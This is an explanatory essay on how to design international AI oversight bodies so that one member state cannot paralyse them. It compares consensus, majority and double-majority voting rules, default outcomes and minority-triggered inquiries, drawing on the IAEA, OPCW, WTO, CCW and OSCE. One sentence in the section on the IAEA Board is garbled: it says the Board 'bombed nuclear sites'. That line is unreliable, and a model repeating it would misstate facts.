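# Designing AI oversight bodies that one member cannot paralyse

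## How an oversight body works and where one member can stop it

An oversight body is an institution that checks whether others follow a set of rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. Within a country, a commission may license nuclear reactors or police election spending. These are all standing bodies, with a continuing mandate, members and staff, unlike a conference, which meets and disperses.

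A standing oversight body depends on the governments it watches for votes, money, appointments and entry to the places it inspects. It is paralysed when one actor withholds one of these and the body can no longer perform a core function that most of its members want performed. The state, official or funder responsible is called the blocking member, and a step in the procedure where its refusal alone is enough to block the function is called a veto point.

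Governments now face this problem with artificial intelligence. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to the AFP report in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reported a softer request, that states "begin discussions". It also listed elements of the framework, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The list does not include a voting rule, a budget or a right of entry for inspectors.

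*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. But AFP described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead, and Guterres warned that two countries and a few companies hold the capacity to turn AI into weapons. He leaves office at the end of December. Whoever drafts the framework after him will be writing rules for a body whose success or failure depends far more on one or two states than on its other members.

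### The parts of a standing body

Most international bodies have an assembly of all members, which meets about once a year and controls the budget. At the IAEA this is the General Conference, where each state has one vote under the agency's 1956 Statute. The Conference approves the budget, admits new members and elects most members of a smaller council, the Board of Governors.

The council meets through the year and takes most of the decisions that matter to an inspected state. Powerful states can count on a seat, but they have one vote each, like every other member. At the IAEA, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading state of any region that has none among the ten, and the Conference elects twenty-two others. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that created the OPCW, regional groups fill the 41 seats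 of the Executive Council, and in each region a fixed number go as a rule to the states with the largest chemical industries.

A secretariat under a director-general does the daily work and employs the inspectors. Both treaties forbid its staff to take instructions from any government. The IAEA's Board appoints the director-general with the General Conference's approval, while the OPCW's Conference appoints its director-general on the Council's recommendation.

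Many bodies add a panel of independent people who serve as individuals. Some panels only advise, like the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The committees that monitor the UN human rights treaties review states' reports and publish their conclusions. Other panels rule on disputes, as the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body did until the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

If IAEA inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board, which is made up of member governments, decides whether there was a breach. If it finds one, it calls on the state to put it right and reports the matter to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. Only at the Security Council does a single state have a formal veto, since any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

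A national commission does the same work with fewer people. A small group of commissioners votes on rules, licences and penalties, and a professional staff investigates. The legislature has roughly the assembly's role, writing the mandate and approving the funding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Blocks usually come from outside the commission, for instance when a president nominates nobody, a legislative chamber confirms nobody, or a finance ministry delays the budget.

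### One request, from filing to finding

Suppose a treaty on advanced AI has created an agency with sixty member states, a council of fifteen, a secretariat and a panel of nine independent experts. Its drafters were in a hurry and required agreement at every step. One member state, Norvia, suspects that a company in another member state, Estmark, is training a larger model than the treaty allows without declaring it. Norvia asks the agency to inspect the company's data centre.

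1. Norvia files the request with the secretariat. The director-general must certify it as complete before anyone else sees it, and has no deadline for doing so. A director-general who wants Estmark's support for a second term can leave it in a drawer.
2. The request reaches the council, which acts by consensus: a decision passes if no member present formally objects. Estmark sits on the council and objects.
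3. Perhaps Estmark would rather not object in public, and asks for more time. The council adjourns, then adjourns again. The charter has no rule for a council that fails to decide, so the default outcome (what happens when the body takes no decision) is that nobody inspects anything.
4. Say the council does approve. The agency needs a chief inspector to lead the team, the post is vacant, and every council member must agree on the candidate. Estmark has turned down each name for a year.
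5. The team needs money. A third of the inspection budget comes from Estmark as a voluntary contribution, which it may stop at will, and it stops.
6. The inspectors travel anyway. Estmark refuses them visas, or lets them into the country and then allows the company to keep the server logs locked.
7. The team writes up what it has, and the expert panel must confirm the findings. The panel's quorum, the number of members who must be present for it to act lawfully, is seven of nine. Two seats are empty. One expert, an Estmark national, stays at home, and the six who remain cannot meet.
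8. If the panel does confirm the report, the council must agree to publish it, again by consensus. Estmark objects, and the finding stays in a safe.

The eight steps contain six kinds of veto point: voting, default outcomes, appointments, quorum, money and access. Estmark needs only one of them to stop the body, so a charter that closes seven steps and leaves the eighth open gains little against a government that reads it carefully. Each closed step still forces a member to obstruct somewhere more visible. An objection in the council can be traced to the member who made it, while a vacancy, an adjournment or a late payment can pass for ordinary bureaucratic trouble for years.

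The step at which Estmark refuses also affects what the other members learn. If Estmark stops the request at any of the first five steps, no inspectors go and the other members have only Norvia's suspicion. Inspectors who are locked out at step six can at least report that.

### The same request under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Drafters can prevent one member from blocking many of these steps, as the Chemical Weapons Convention shows. Under *Article IX*, any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory. The requesting state sends the demand to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time, so neither can hide it from the other. The Director-General checks it against the formal requirements and, if something is missing, must help the requesting state complete it. Preparations then begin at once. The inspected state may get as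 little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its border.

The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, which is 31 votes out of 41. The two states in the dispute may not take part in the decision, so if both sit on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can ensure that the inspection proceeds by not voting to stop it. Under the same article, the Council's deliberations may not delay the process, so the inspection also goes ahead if they run past the deadline. Inaction would therefore protect Norvia, whereas in the invented agency it protected Estmark.

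The treaty also protects the inspected state. The Council may stop a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and may later consider charging the cost to a state that abused the right to request inspections. The inspected state may shield sensitive installations that have nothing to do with the treaty and may propose alternatives to full access. These rules give substantial protection to a government worried about industrial espionage, and an AI company would presumably want at least as much for its model weights.

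The host must provide access, but inspectors cannot use force if it refuses. They can record the refusal, and the final report must assess how far the host cooperated. The Director-General must send the report promptly to every member, with no vote on publication. The Council then decides whether a breach occurred, which requires two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. It takes fourteen reluctant governments to prevent a conclusion, so no single state can do it alone.

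No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so the procedure has never been tested against a host determined to resist it. Removing the veto points also does not ensure that any government will be willing to make the accusation.

### What paralysis is not

People often call a body paralysed when it has only made a decision they dislike. In June 2018 a British-led proposal for a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria won the two-thirds majority it needed at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). That November members voted down a Russian-backed draft decision, with 82 against and 30 in favour, according to the Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2018). Russia lost both votes, and the organisation kept working. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2021), a Washington think tank with hawkish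 views on Russia, concluded that open ballots and the two-thirds rule had let Moscow delay the OPCW's work but not halt it. In 2023 Russia lost its Executive Council seat for the first time, which FDD (2024) attributed partly to rules that let strong majorities get past obstruction. A lost vote can be unfair, and the loser may have a point about bloc voting, but the body has still made a decision.

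A harder case is a proposal that wins 60 per cent of the vote but fails under a two-thirds rule. If it concerned a core function, the body is paralysed to that extent, but more than a third of the voters blocked it. Rules against a single blocking member do not help there, and perhaps they should not, since a minority of that size often has objections the majority should consider.

A lawful objection does not paralyse an oversight body if the other members can still do the work. Under Article IX, a host state may refuse to admit an observer from the state that accused it, but the refusal goes into the final report and the inspection continues. Similarly, an amendment to the IAEA Statute binds all members once two thirds of them have accepted it, and a state that does not accept it may leave. Being lawful does not make an objection harmless, since most vetoes are lawful too. The permanent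 members of the Security Council, for example, act within the UN Charter when they use theirs.

From outside, a weak mandate looks much like obstruction by one member. The OPCW, as FDD pointed out in 2021, cannot demand access to a suspect site that a state has not declared unless a member state asks it to. When it stays away from such a site, the reason is that the treaty never gave it the power to act on its own initiative, not that a member is blocking it. Fixing this requires renegotiating the mandate, since better voting rules would change nothing. The two problems can still share an origin, because a mandate is often weak because one powerful state refused to sign anything stronger.

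The phrase "most of its members" in the definition of paralysis is also open to a serious objection, because it counts states as equals when they are far from equal in AI. A majority of governments with no advanced AI developers on their territory could vote for inspections that fall entirely on two or three others. Those two or three might reasonably answer that they will join only if they have a veto, and that a body without them would have little to oversee.

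The founders of the IAEA faced the same difficulty with nuclear technology. Their statute was to enter into force once eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agency therefore needed most of the nuclear powers of the day to ratify before it could begin, but no single one of them could block it.

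## Consensus, majority voting and vetoes

The IAEA's ratification rule applied only once, before the agency opened. A voting rule likewise sets how many members must agree, and therefore how few can block a decision, but it applies to every decision a body makes after it opens.

### The main voting rules

Under strict unanimity, every member must vote yes, so an abstention blocks a proposal just as a no vote does. Under consensus, only a formal objection blocks a proposal. A delegate who dislikes one can stay silent or leave the room, and their government never has to endorse it, which diplomats value a good deal. But under either rule, one determined member can block a proposal.

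If a body counts only votes cast, a simple majority needs more votes for a proposal than against it, and a two-thirds majority needs at least twice as many for as against. If it counts all members, as the OPCW's Executive Council does when it rules on a breach, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The difference can decide the result. On 10 June 2026 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Twenty-one members voted in favour, three voted against and ten abstained, according to the Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026), and Venezuela could not take part. Here is how those votes would have fared under five rules:

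| Rule | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | Fails, three members objected |
| Simple majority of votes cast (the Board's rule) | 13 of 24 | Passes |
| Two thirds of votes cast | 16 of 24 | Passes |
| Majority of all members | 18 of 35 | Passes |
| Two thirds of all members | 24 of 35 | Fails by three votes |

Some members would probably have voted differently under a different rule, since abstaining is less comfortable when it helps defeat a resolution. But a majority of two thirds of all members is still hard to reach when a third of them would rather not take sides.

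Some bodies give their members unequal votes. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a country's votes depend mostly on its quota, the amount of capital it subscribes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and the biggest decisions require 85 per cent, so it can block them alone, although no rule explicitly gives it a veto. If an AI agency weighted votes by computing power and required a two-thirds majority, the United States would probably hold more than a third of the votes and so could also block decisions alone.

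A double majority requires a proposal to win two separate counts. Most laws in the Council of the European Union need the support of 55 per cent of member states, and those states must contain 65 per cent of the EU's population. Three large countries could together hold more than 35 per cent of the population and block a law, so the EU treaties require a blocking minority to include at least four states.

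### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose each of n members independently accepts a proposal with probability p. Under a unanimity rule, the proposal passes with probability p^n. In a body of 35, a proposal passes about 49 per cent of the time if p is 98 per cent. In a body of 166, the size of the WTO, it passes only about 19 per cent of the time even if p is 99 per cent. To have an even chance of passing there, p would need to be about 99.6 per cent.

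For a two-thirds rule, one adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which enough members accept:

Σ C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from m to n

Here m is two thirds of n, rounded up, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. The table compares the two rules. In the last two columns, each member's chance of accepting is much lower, at 80 per cent.

| Members | Unanimity, p = 0.99 | Unanimity, p = 0.98 | Unanimity, p = 0.80 | Two thirds, p = 0.80 |
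|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86% | 74% | 3.5% | 94% |
| 35 | 70% | 49% | 0.04% | 97% |
| 166 | 19% | 3.5% | practically 0 | over 99.9% |

Adding members makes unanimity harder to reach, but it makes a two-thirds majority easier to reach if each member is more than two-thirds likely to accept a proposal. The two-thirds rule still filters out weak proposals. If each of 166 members has a 60 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, it has only about a 4 per cent chance of passing.

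Governments do not decide independently. Many act in blocs, and if the WTO's 166 members behaved as 40 blocs, the chance of consensus would rise from 19 per cent to about 67 per cent. Chairs also hold a proposal back until delegates have negotiated away most of the objections, and a small state that finds itself alone in opposition usually gives in. This is why large consensus bodies pass many routine proposals that would probably fail if each member decided independently.

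The formula is too optimistic when one government has resolved to block a proposal. A group of WTO members has negotiated an agreement to make foreign investment easier and wants to add it to the organisation's rules. By October 2026 the agreement had 131 participants, 79 per cent of the membership. They had proposed adding it twelve times and failed each time, at least once because of India alone, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). If each attempt had an independent 19 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twelve would be about 92 per cent. The attempts were not independent, because the same government was the main objector each time and its reasons had not changed.

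### Why the WTO does not vote

The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, provided only for voting and never used the word "consensus", as *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out. Its members still came to decide without votes, and the drafters of the WTO's founding agreement wrote this practice into Article IX. Under that article, members continue to decide by consensus, but if they cannot, "the matter at issue shall be decided by voting". Each member has one vote and a majority of the votes cast is normally enough, so the written rules give no member a general veto.

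In practice every WTO member has a veto. The WTO has held very few votes since 1995. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) gives the example of the vote on Ecuador's accession, which was decided in August 1995. That November the General Council, the body of all members that runs the WTO between ministerial meetings, agreed to seek consensus first on accessions and waivers (temporary exemptions from a rule) as well. No member has openly called for a majority vote even on the blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, although the law firm Steptoe argues in *Tensions between consensus and voting in WTO decision-making* that there is a clear legal basis for one.

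Van den Bossche, who once chaired the WTO's Appellate Body, explains members' reluctance to vote by the value they place on consensus. It gives each of them, at least in theory, an equal voice, and it makes the losers of an argument more likely to comply. Members also avoid votes out of self-interest. A government that calls a vote on another member's objection has to expect a vote on its own next time, and almost every member has some tariff or subsidy that it would not want to put to a majority of the other 165.

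Article IX of the WTO agreement makes a vote harder to start because it sets no deadline for reaching consensus and does not require anyone to call a vote if consensus fails. Waivers are an exception on paper. Members have at most 90 days to seek consensus on a waiver, after which three quarters of them can grant it. Members have still decided waivers by consensus, so a deadline alone does not make governments willing to vote.

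Members also cannot vote on some decisions. They may add an agreement among only some of them to the WTO's rules "exclusively by consensus", which is why the investment agreement cannot go to a vote. Amending that provision, or the consensus rule in Article IX, requires every member's acceptance. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, calls these provisions "doubly locked", meaning that members need consensus to use them and unanimity to change them. A two-thirds majority can submit an amendment to members for acceptance, but any government that wants to keep its veto can refuse indefinitely.

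Australia argued in 2026 that no amendment is necessary, because voting is already lawful and only habit prevents it. The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) Group reply that 75 years of constant practice have made consensus the operative rule. The text supports Australia's position, but a vote that a third of the members regard as illegitimate might settle very little.

The firmest defenders of the consensus rule are mostly poor countries. Third World Network reported in July 2026 that most developing and least-developed countries opposed any change to the current practice. The ACP and African groups see consensus as protecting the smallest members from the powerful, and they call it non-negotiable. But the veto they defend has kept the investment agreement out of the WTO, even though 40 of the ACP's 64 members have joined it.

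Reformers have therefore tried to soften the veto without abolishing it, but each approach has drawbacks. In 2024 Singapore and eight other members proposed that members practise consensus "in a responsible manner", weighing the interests of the whole system. Türkiye reasonably asked how that would work in practice. Australia has suggested keeping the full veto for fundamental decisions while letting procedural ones pass unless an important part of the interests concerned maintains its opposition. That would deal with tactics like the one the United States used in 2021, when it blocked a meeting's agenda to prevent Venezuela from obtaining a panel on US trade restrictions. But members would then argue over which decisions are procedural. Under a silence procedure, a text passes if nobody objects by a deadline, but Naidu warns that an overstretched delegation that misses the deadline would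 consent by accident.

These efforts have made little progress. A day of talks on reform at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced "no meaningful outcome", according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). A two-day General Council meeting later in the year also ended without decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Drafters of a new body will find it far easier to get the voting rule right before the charter enters into force, because if the charter makes a veto as hard to amend as the WTO's, the members who benefit from the veto will decide whether to keep it.

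### How the IAEA's Board votes

The IAEA's Board of Governors also prefers to agree without a vote. When it cannot, most questions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and the amount of the budget needs a two-thirds majority. Abstentions do not count as votes.

Iran has tested the arrangement. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, which let the agency check its nuclear material. That November the Board demanded information about Iran's uranium stockpile and bombed nuclear sites. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* gives the vote count. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council (Al-Monitor, 2026).

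| Resolution on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025: finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025: demand for information | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026: declare uranium and admit inspectors | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026: report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted against all four. Under consensus, either could have blocked each of them. The abstainers could also have blocked them if the Board had needed the votes of two thirds of all its members, because even the 23 votes in September were one short of the 24 required. The Board could act because it decides by a majority and doesn't count abstentions.

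After the September vote, Iran's mission complained that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually". The complaint has no legal force, but a unanimous finding would have been much harder for Tehran to dismiss as the work of Washington and its allies. Every vote lets the losing side say that the body has been captured, and the findings of a body that votes often may carry less weight with the states that abstained.

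The majority also has no power beyond the Board. Three months after telling Iran to let inspectors verify the uranium, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Gulf Daily News' *IAEA reports Tehran to UN Security Council* noted that Russia and China have vetoes there and that concrete action was unlikely.

Governments accept majority voting on the IAEA Board in Vienna but refuse it at the WTO, partly because the two bodies' decisions have different legal effects. A Board resolution states a finding or makes a demand without placing a new legal obligation on the state that loses the vote, whereas a WTO decision can change what a member owes the others. Most oversight decisions, such as opening an inquiry, appointing a team or publishing a report, are like the Board's. It should therefore be easier to persuade states to accept majority rule for these than for new limits on what they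 may build.

### Weapons talks under consensus

Consensus also changes the wording of texts that do pass. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, booby traps and similar arms, decide by consensus. For more than a decade they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. An expert group's mandate required it to formulate elements of an agreement "by consensus" (CCW, 2025).

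The group finished by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, according to Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes first. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), they stripped widely supported provisions of references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text was also narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still considered the result good enough to start negotiations from.

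The review conference in Geneva in November was to decide whether to start them. The week before it, two smaller CCW meetings ended without even adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to an agenda only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and avoided politics, and if any one state could stop the slot. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia's target was the European Union, which has used its time as an observer to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Many international forums would have settled such a dispute by majority vote, but the CCW's practice does not allow this.

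When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority backed them early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then changed. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark words still in dispute. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed able to explain, and overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned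 prohibitions and restrictions.

The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether its text will be binding. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a "significant step forward" and noted that consensus ruled out anything stronger. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both officials have a point, since without consensus the two largest military powers might not take part. But the majority gave up its main demand in return for a process that either power can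 stop again in 2028.

The same governments do vote on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where 156 states backed a resolution on them in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a ban. Assembly resolutions are not binding, so states give up little by voting yes.

The CCW also has a way around its consensus practice. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and that if a majority of the parties agree, at least 65 of the 128, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. They might therefore be able to open talks, if all of them were willing to offend Russia and the United States. But Article 8 has the conference adopt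 a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so a blocking member could reasonably argue that it can still veto the result.

The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member forum that also meets in Geneva, shows how long this can last. Its rules require consensus for every decision, including its annual work programme, and it has not produced a treaty since 1996. For years Pakistan has blocked negotiations on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, arguing that a ban would lock in India's larger stockpile. Pakistan is defending a vital interest, as a veto is meant to allow, but the other members have still lost their negotiating forum.

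India would not let the Conference forward the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India then declined to sign. The treaty could also take effect only after all 44 states on a list had ratified it. Thirty years later, nine of those ratifications are still missing, so the treaty is not in force.

### The case for letting powerful members block

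The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the standard analysis of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A person choosing a rule faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions impose on someone who did not agree to them. They fall as more people must agree, and disappear under unanimity because anyone can block a decision that would hurt them. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. They rise as more people must agree, and very steeply near unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand more in return for agreeing. The best rule minimises the sum of these costs, and it need not be a simple majority.

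On this analysis, states have reasonable grounds to disagree about the voting threshold. The few with advanced AI developers would hold out for a veto because they would bear nearly all the external costs of a strict decision, so the best rule for them is close to unanimity. The others would prefer a low threshold because they would bear few of those costs and would gain from the oversight.

The American law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes found a similar difficulty in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014). One vote per state does not account for how much each state has at stake, and unanimity encourages holdouts. They concluded that every existing system is unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to design a rule that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects its members' legitimate interests. They suggested quadratic voting, though they did not expect governments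 to adopt it soon. Members would buy votes on the issues they care about at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes would cost a hundred times as much as one.

The legal scholar Richard Steinberg added the role of power to this account in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), a study of bargaining in GATT and the WTO. He argued that the United States and Europe accepted formally equal votes because decisions were made by consensus, so the votes didn't matter. Their large markets still let them set the agenda informally and threaten to move elsewhere. At the end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO, they left the old GATT and took their market access with them, so other countries had to accept the whole new package or lose that access. He thought that if the weaker majority had been able to outvote them, they would have ignored the results or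 left.

A majority can adopt a text over a powerful state's objection, but it cannot make that state take part. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions gave up on consensus forums and concluded their own treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. India refused to sign the comprehensive test ban treaty. After UNESCO's members voted in 2011 to admit Palestine, the United States stopped paying its dues, and in 2018 it left.

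### Replies to the case for vetoes

Powerful states have remained in bodies that outvoted them. Russia has lost votes at the OPCW and is still a member, and Russia and China have lost four votes in a row on Iran at the IAEA without leaving. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both can block enforcement with their vetoes in the UN Security Council. Still, it suggests that a state may tolerate majority rule over inspections if it keeps control of what happens to it afterwards.

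Members also use vetoes over matters much less important than their vital interests. Van den Bossche recalls that GATT's members expected one another to block decisions only when a vital interest was at stake. India objected to the investment agreement, which would have imposed no obligation on it, because it opposed agreements among only some members and wanted progress on older issues first. Russia held up meetings about mines and explosive remnants over when the EU could speak. Buchanan and Tullock's external costs are a reason to protect a state from decisions that would hurt it, but not to let it veto an agreement among other states or a meeting's agenda.

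An oversight body could require an objecting member to show what it stands to lose. Argentina has proposed something like this at the WTO, with the objector giving written reasons and bearing the burden of proof. The difficulty is choosing who judges whether the interest at stake is vital. The veto becomes a majority vote if the other members decide, but the requirement doesn't limit the veto if the objector decides for itself.

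Consensus also "inherently favours the status quo", according to *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization*. When a trade body fails to agree, its old rules stay in place and its members go on trading under them. In a new field there may be no rules yet, so a government content with that can get everything it wants by blocking agreement. Delay is even more harmful with AI, because the systems change a great deal between meetings.

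Drafters can choose a rule between a veto for everyone and a bare majority. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already controls, and the tighter limits bind every party. The parties must try for consensus first. If they fail, they can adopt the change by two thirds of those voting, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Every UN member state has joined. The parties have always reached consensus, presumably in part because each knows that the others could hold a vote. The option to vote at the WTO has no such effect, because nobody expects it to be used.

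An AI body could copy the arrangement by requiring two thirds of all voting members and a majority of the states that host advanced developers. Whether this prevents a single-state veto would depend on how many states host such developers. If only two do, each has a veto, because a majority of two is two. With three host states, a majority is two, and with five it is three. The United States and China would probably press for the narrowest definition of an advanced developer. A definition that included Britain, France and South Korea would still let the host states block a decision as a group, but none could do so alone.

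## What happens when the body cannot decide

The voting rule determines who can block a decision, but how much a member gains by blocking depends on the default outcome. If inspections don't happen unless the council approves them, a government that can block decisions can prevent an inspection simply by objecting. If inspections go ahead unless the council stops them, the same government has to find allies.

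A simple model illustrates how the effect of the same veto depends on the default. Suppose a council is choosing how strict its inspections will be, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (inspectors on site day and night). The majority wants 8. One member wants 2 and can veto any proposal, so it will accept only proposals at least as close to 2 as the default is. If the default is 0, the most the majority can get is 4. If the default is 2, the member refuses every change. If the default is 10, it accepts the majority's 8, because 10 would be worse. In general, a member whose preferred level is b accepts a proposal x when |x − b| ≤ |d − b|, where d is the default. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of this kind in 1978 to explain how officials get large budgets past voters.

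If strict rules apply by default, a member that wants them can veto any relaxation, leaving the others with rules that nearly all of them find too harsh. Switching from a lenient default to a strict one therefore gives the veto to a different government, and drafters have to decide which of the two they would rather trust with it.

### The second request at the WTO

Under GATT, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. The WTO's founders kept consensus as the general rule for the Dispute Settlement Body, where all members meet to handle disputes, but reversed it for the decisions a defendant would be most tempted to block. Under Article 6 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, members must set up a panel to hear a case no later than the second meeting that has the request on its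 agenda, unless they decide by consensus not to. Because the complainant is also a member, this rule, known as negative consensus, means that nobody can stop the panel without the complainant's agreement.

Brazil is partway through this procedure, contesting two American duties on its goods, one of 25 per cent and another of 12.5 per cent linked to allegations of forced labour. Talks on 25 September 2026 failed. On 24 November Brazil asked for a panel and the United States said it could not agree to one, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). That one objection was enough to block the request, but members left Brazil free to raise the matter again. If it does, they must set up the panel even if the United States still objects. Brazil can also demand a special meeting within 15 days instead of waiting for the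 next regular one. The American objection has therefore delayed the panel by only a few weeks, which the two governments could use to settle.

The Understanding has a default for most other steps at which a defendant might stall. If the defendant does not answer a request for talks within 10 days, the complainant can request a panel directly. If the parties have not agreed on the panel's mandate within 20 days, a standard text applies. If they have not agreed on the panellists by then, either party can ask the Director-General to appoint them.

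At the same November meeting, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the empty seats on the Appellate Body. The United States did not support the proposal, so the seats stayed empty. Of the two objections it made that day, only the one to appointing appeal judges will last. The Director-General can appoint panelists when members cannot agree on them, but no rule fills an Appellate Body seat without the members' agreement.

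Negative consensus works almost automatically, but this also makes frivolous requests hard to stop. Under the Understanding, a government should consider whether a case would be "fruitful" before bringing it, but it makes that judgment itself, and a majority of the other governments cannot reject its request.

### Inspections that only a large majority can stop

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, three quarters of the Executive Council can stop an abusive challenge inspection within 12 hours. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, so a member that asks for more time only helps the inspectors get to the site.

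Article IX also has a gentler procedure. A state can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another state, and the Council must forward the request within 24 hours. The other state then has 10 days to reply. If the reply is evasive, the Council may ask the Director-General to assemble experts, and later it may recommend measures. Both steps need a Council decision, so a state can still benefit from stalling. But the state that asked can abandon this route at any time and demand a challenge inspection, which the Council would struggle to stop. That threat is weaker because no government has ever demanded one.

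### A minority that can start an inquiry

Drafters can also avoid the need for a decision by letting a minority act. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including Russia and the United States, and normally decides by consensus. In 1991 its members agreed in Moscow on a procedure that does not require consensus to produce a fact-finding report on human rights in a member state. Benedek (2025), who has carried out several of its fact-finding missions, describes the procedure's rules and practice in *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE*.

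One state can ask another to invite a mission of experts. If the second state refuses, or the invited mission fails, six states can start an inquiry without its agreement. Ten states can start one if they see a "particularly serious threat" to human rights, according to the Security and Human Rights Monitor. Ten states are less than 18 per cent of the 57 members.

In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 45 states invoked the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, according to the record of the *1369th Special Plenary Meeting of the Permanent Council*. Russia had a seat on that council but could not prevent the invocation. Georgia was one of the 45. On 29 January 2026, 23 states asked for an inquiry into Georgia's own record, according to the Polish government's *Invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism on Georgia* (2026). They appointed a law professor, Patrycja Grzebyk, as sole rapporteur.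 She later presented her findings on the period since spring 2024 to the Permanent Council, according to *Moscow Mechanism expert reports to the OSCE Permanent Council on Georgia*, from the OSCE's human rights office, ODIHR.

Georgia's government called the report inaccurate and biased, and said it had feared from the outset that the 23 states would use the mechanism "selectively and for political motives", according to InterPressNews, a Georgian agency. The charge of selectivity has some force, because ten friendly governments can choose whom to investigate and are unlikely to choose one another. But they can obtain only a report. In the UK government's *OSCE Moscow Mechanism Report on Georgia* (2026), 24 states called on Georgia to carry out the recommendations in full, but Georgia remains free to ignore them. A low threshold is easier to accept for finding facts than for imposing penalties.

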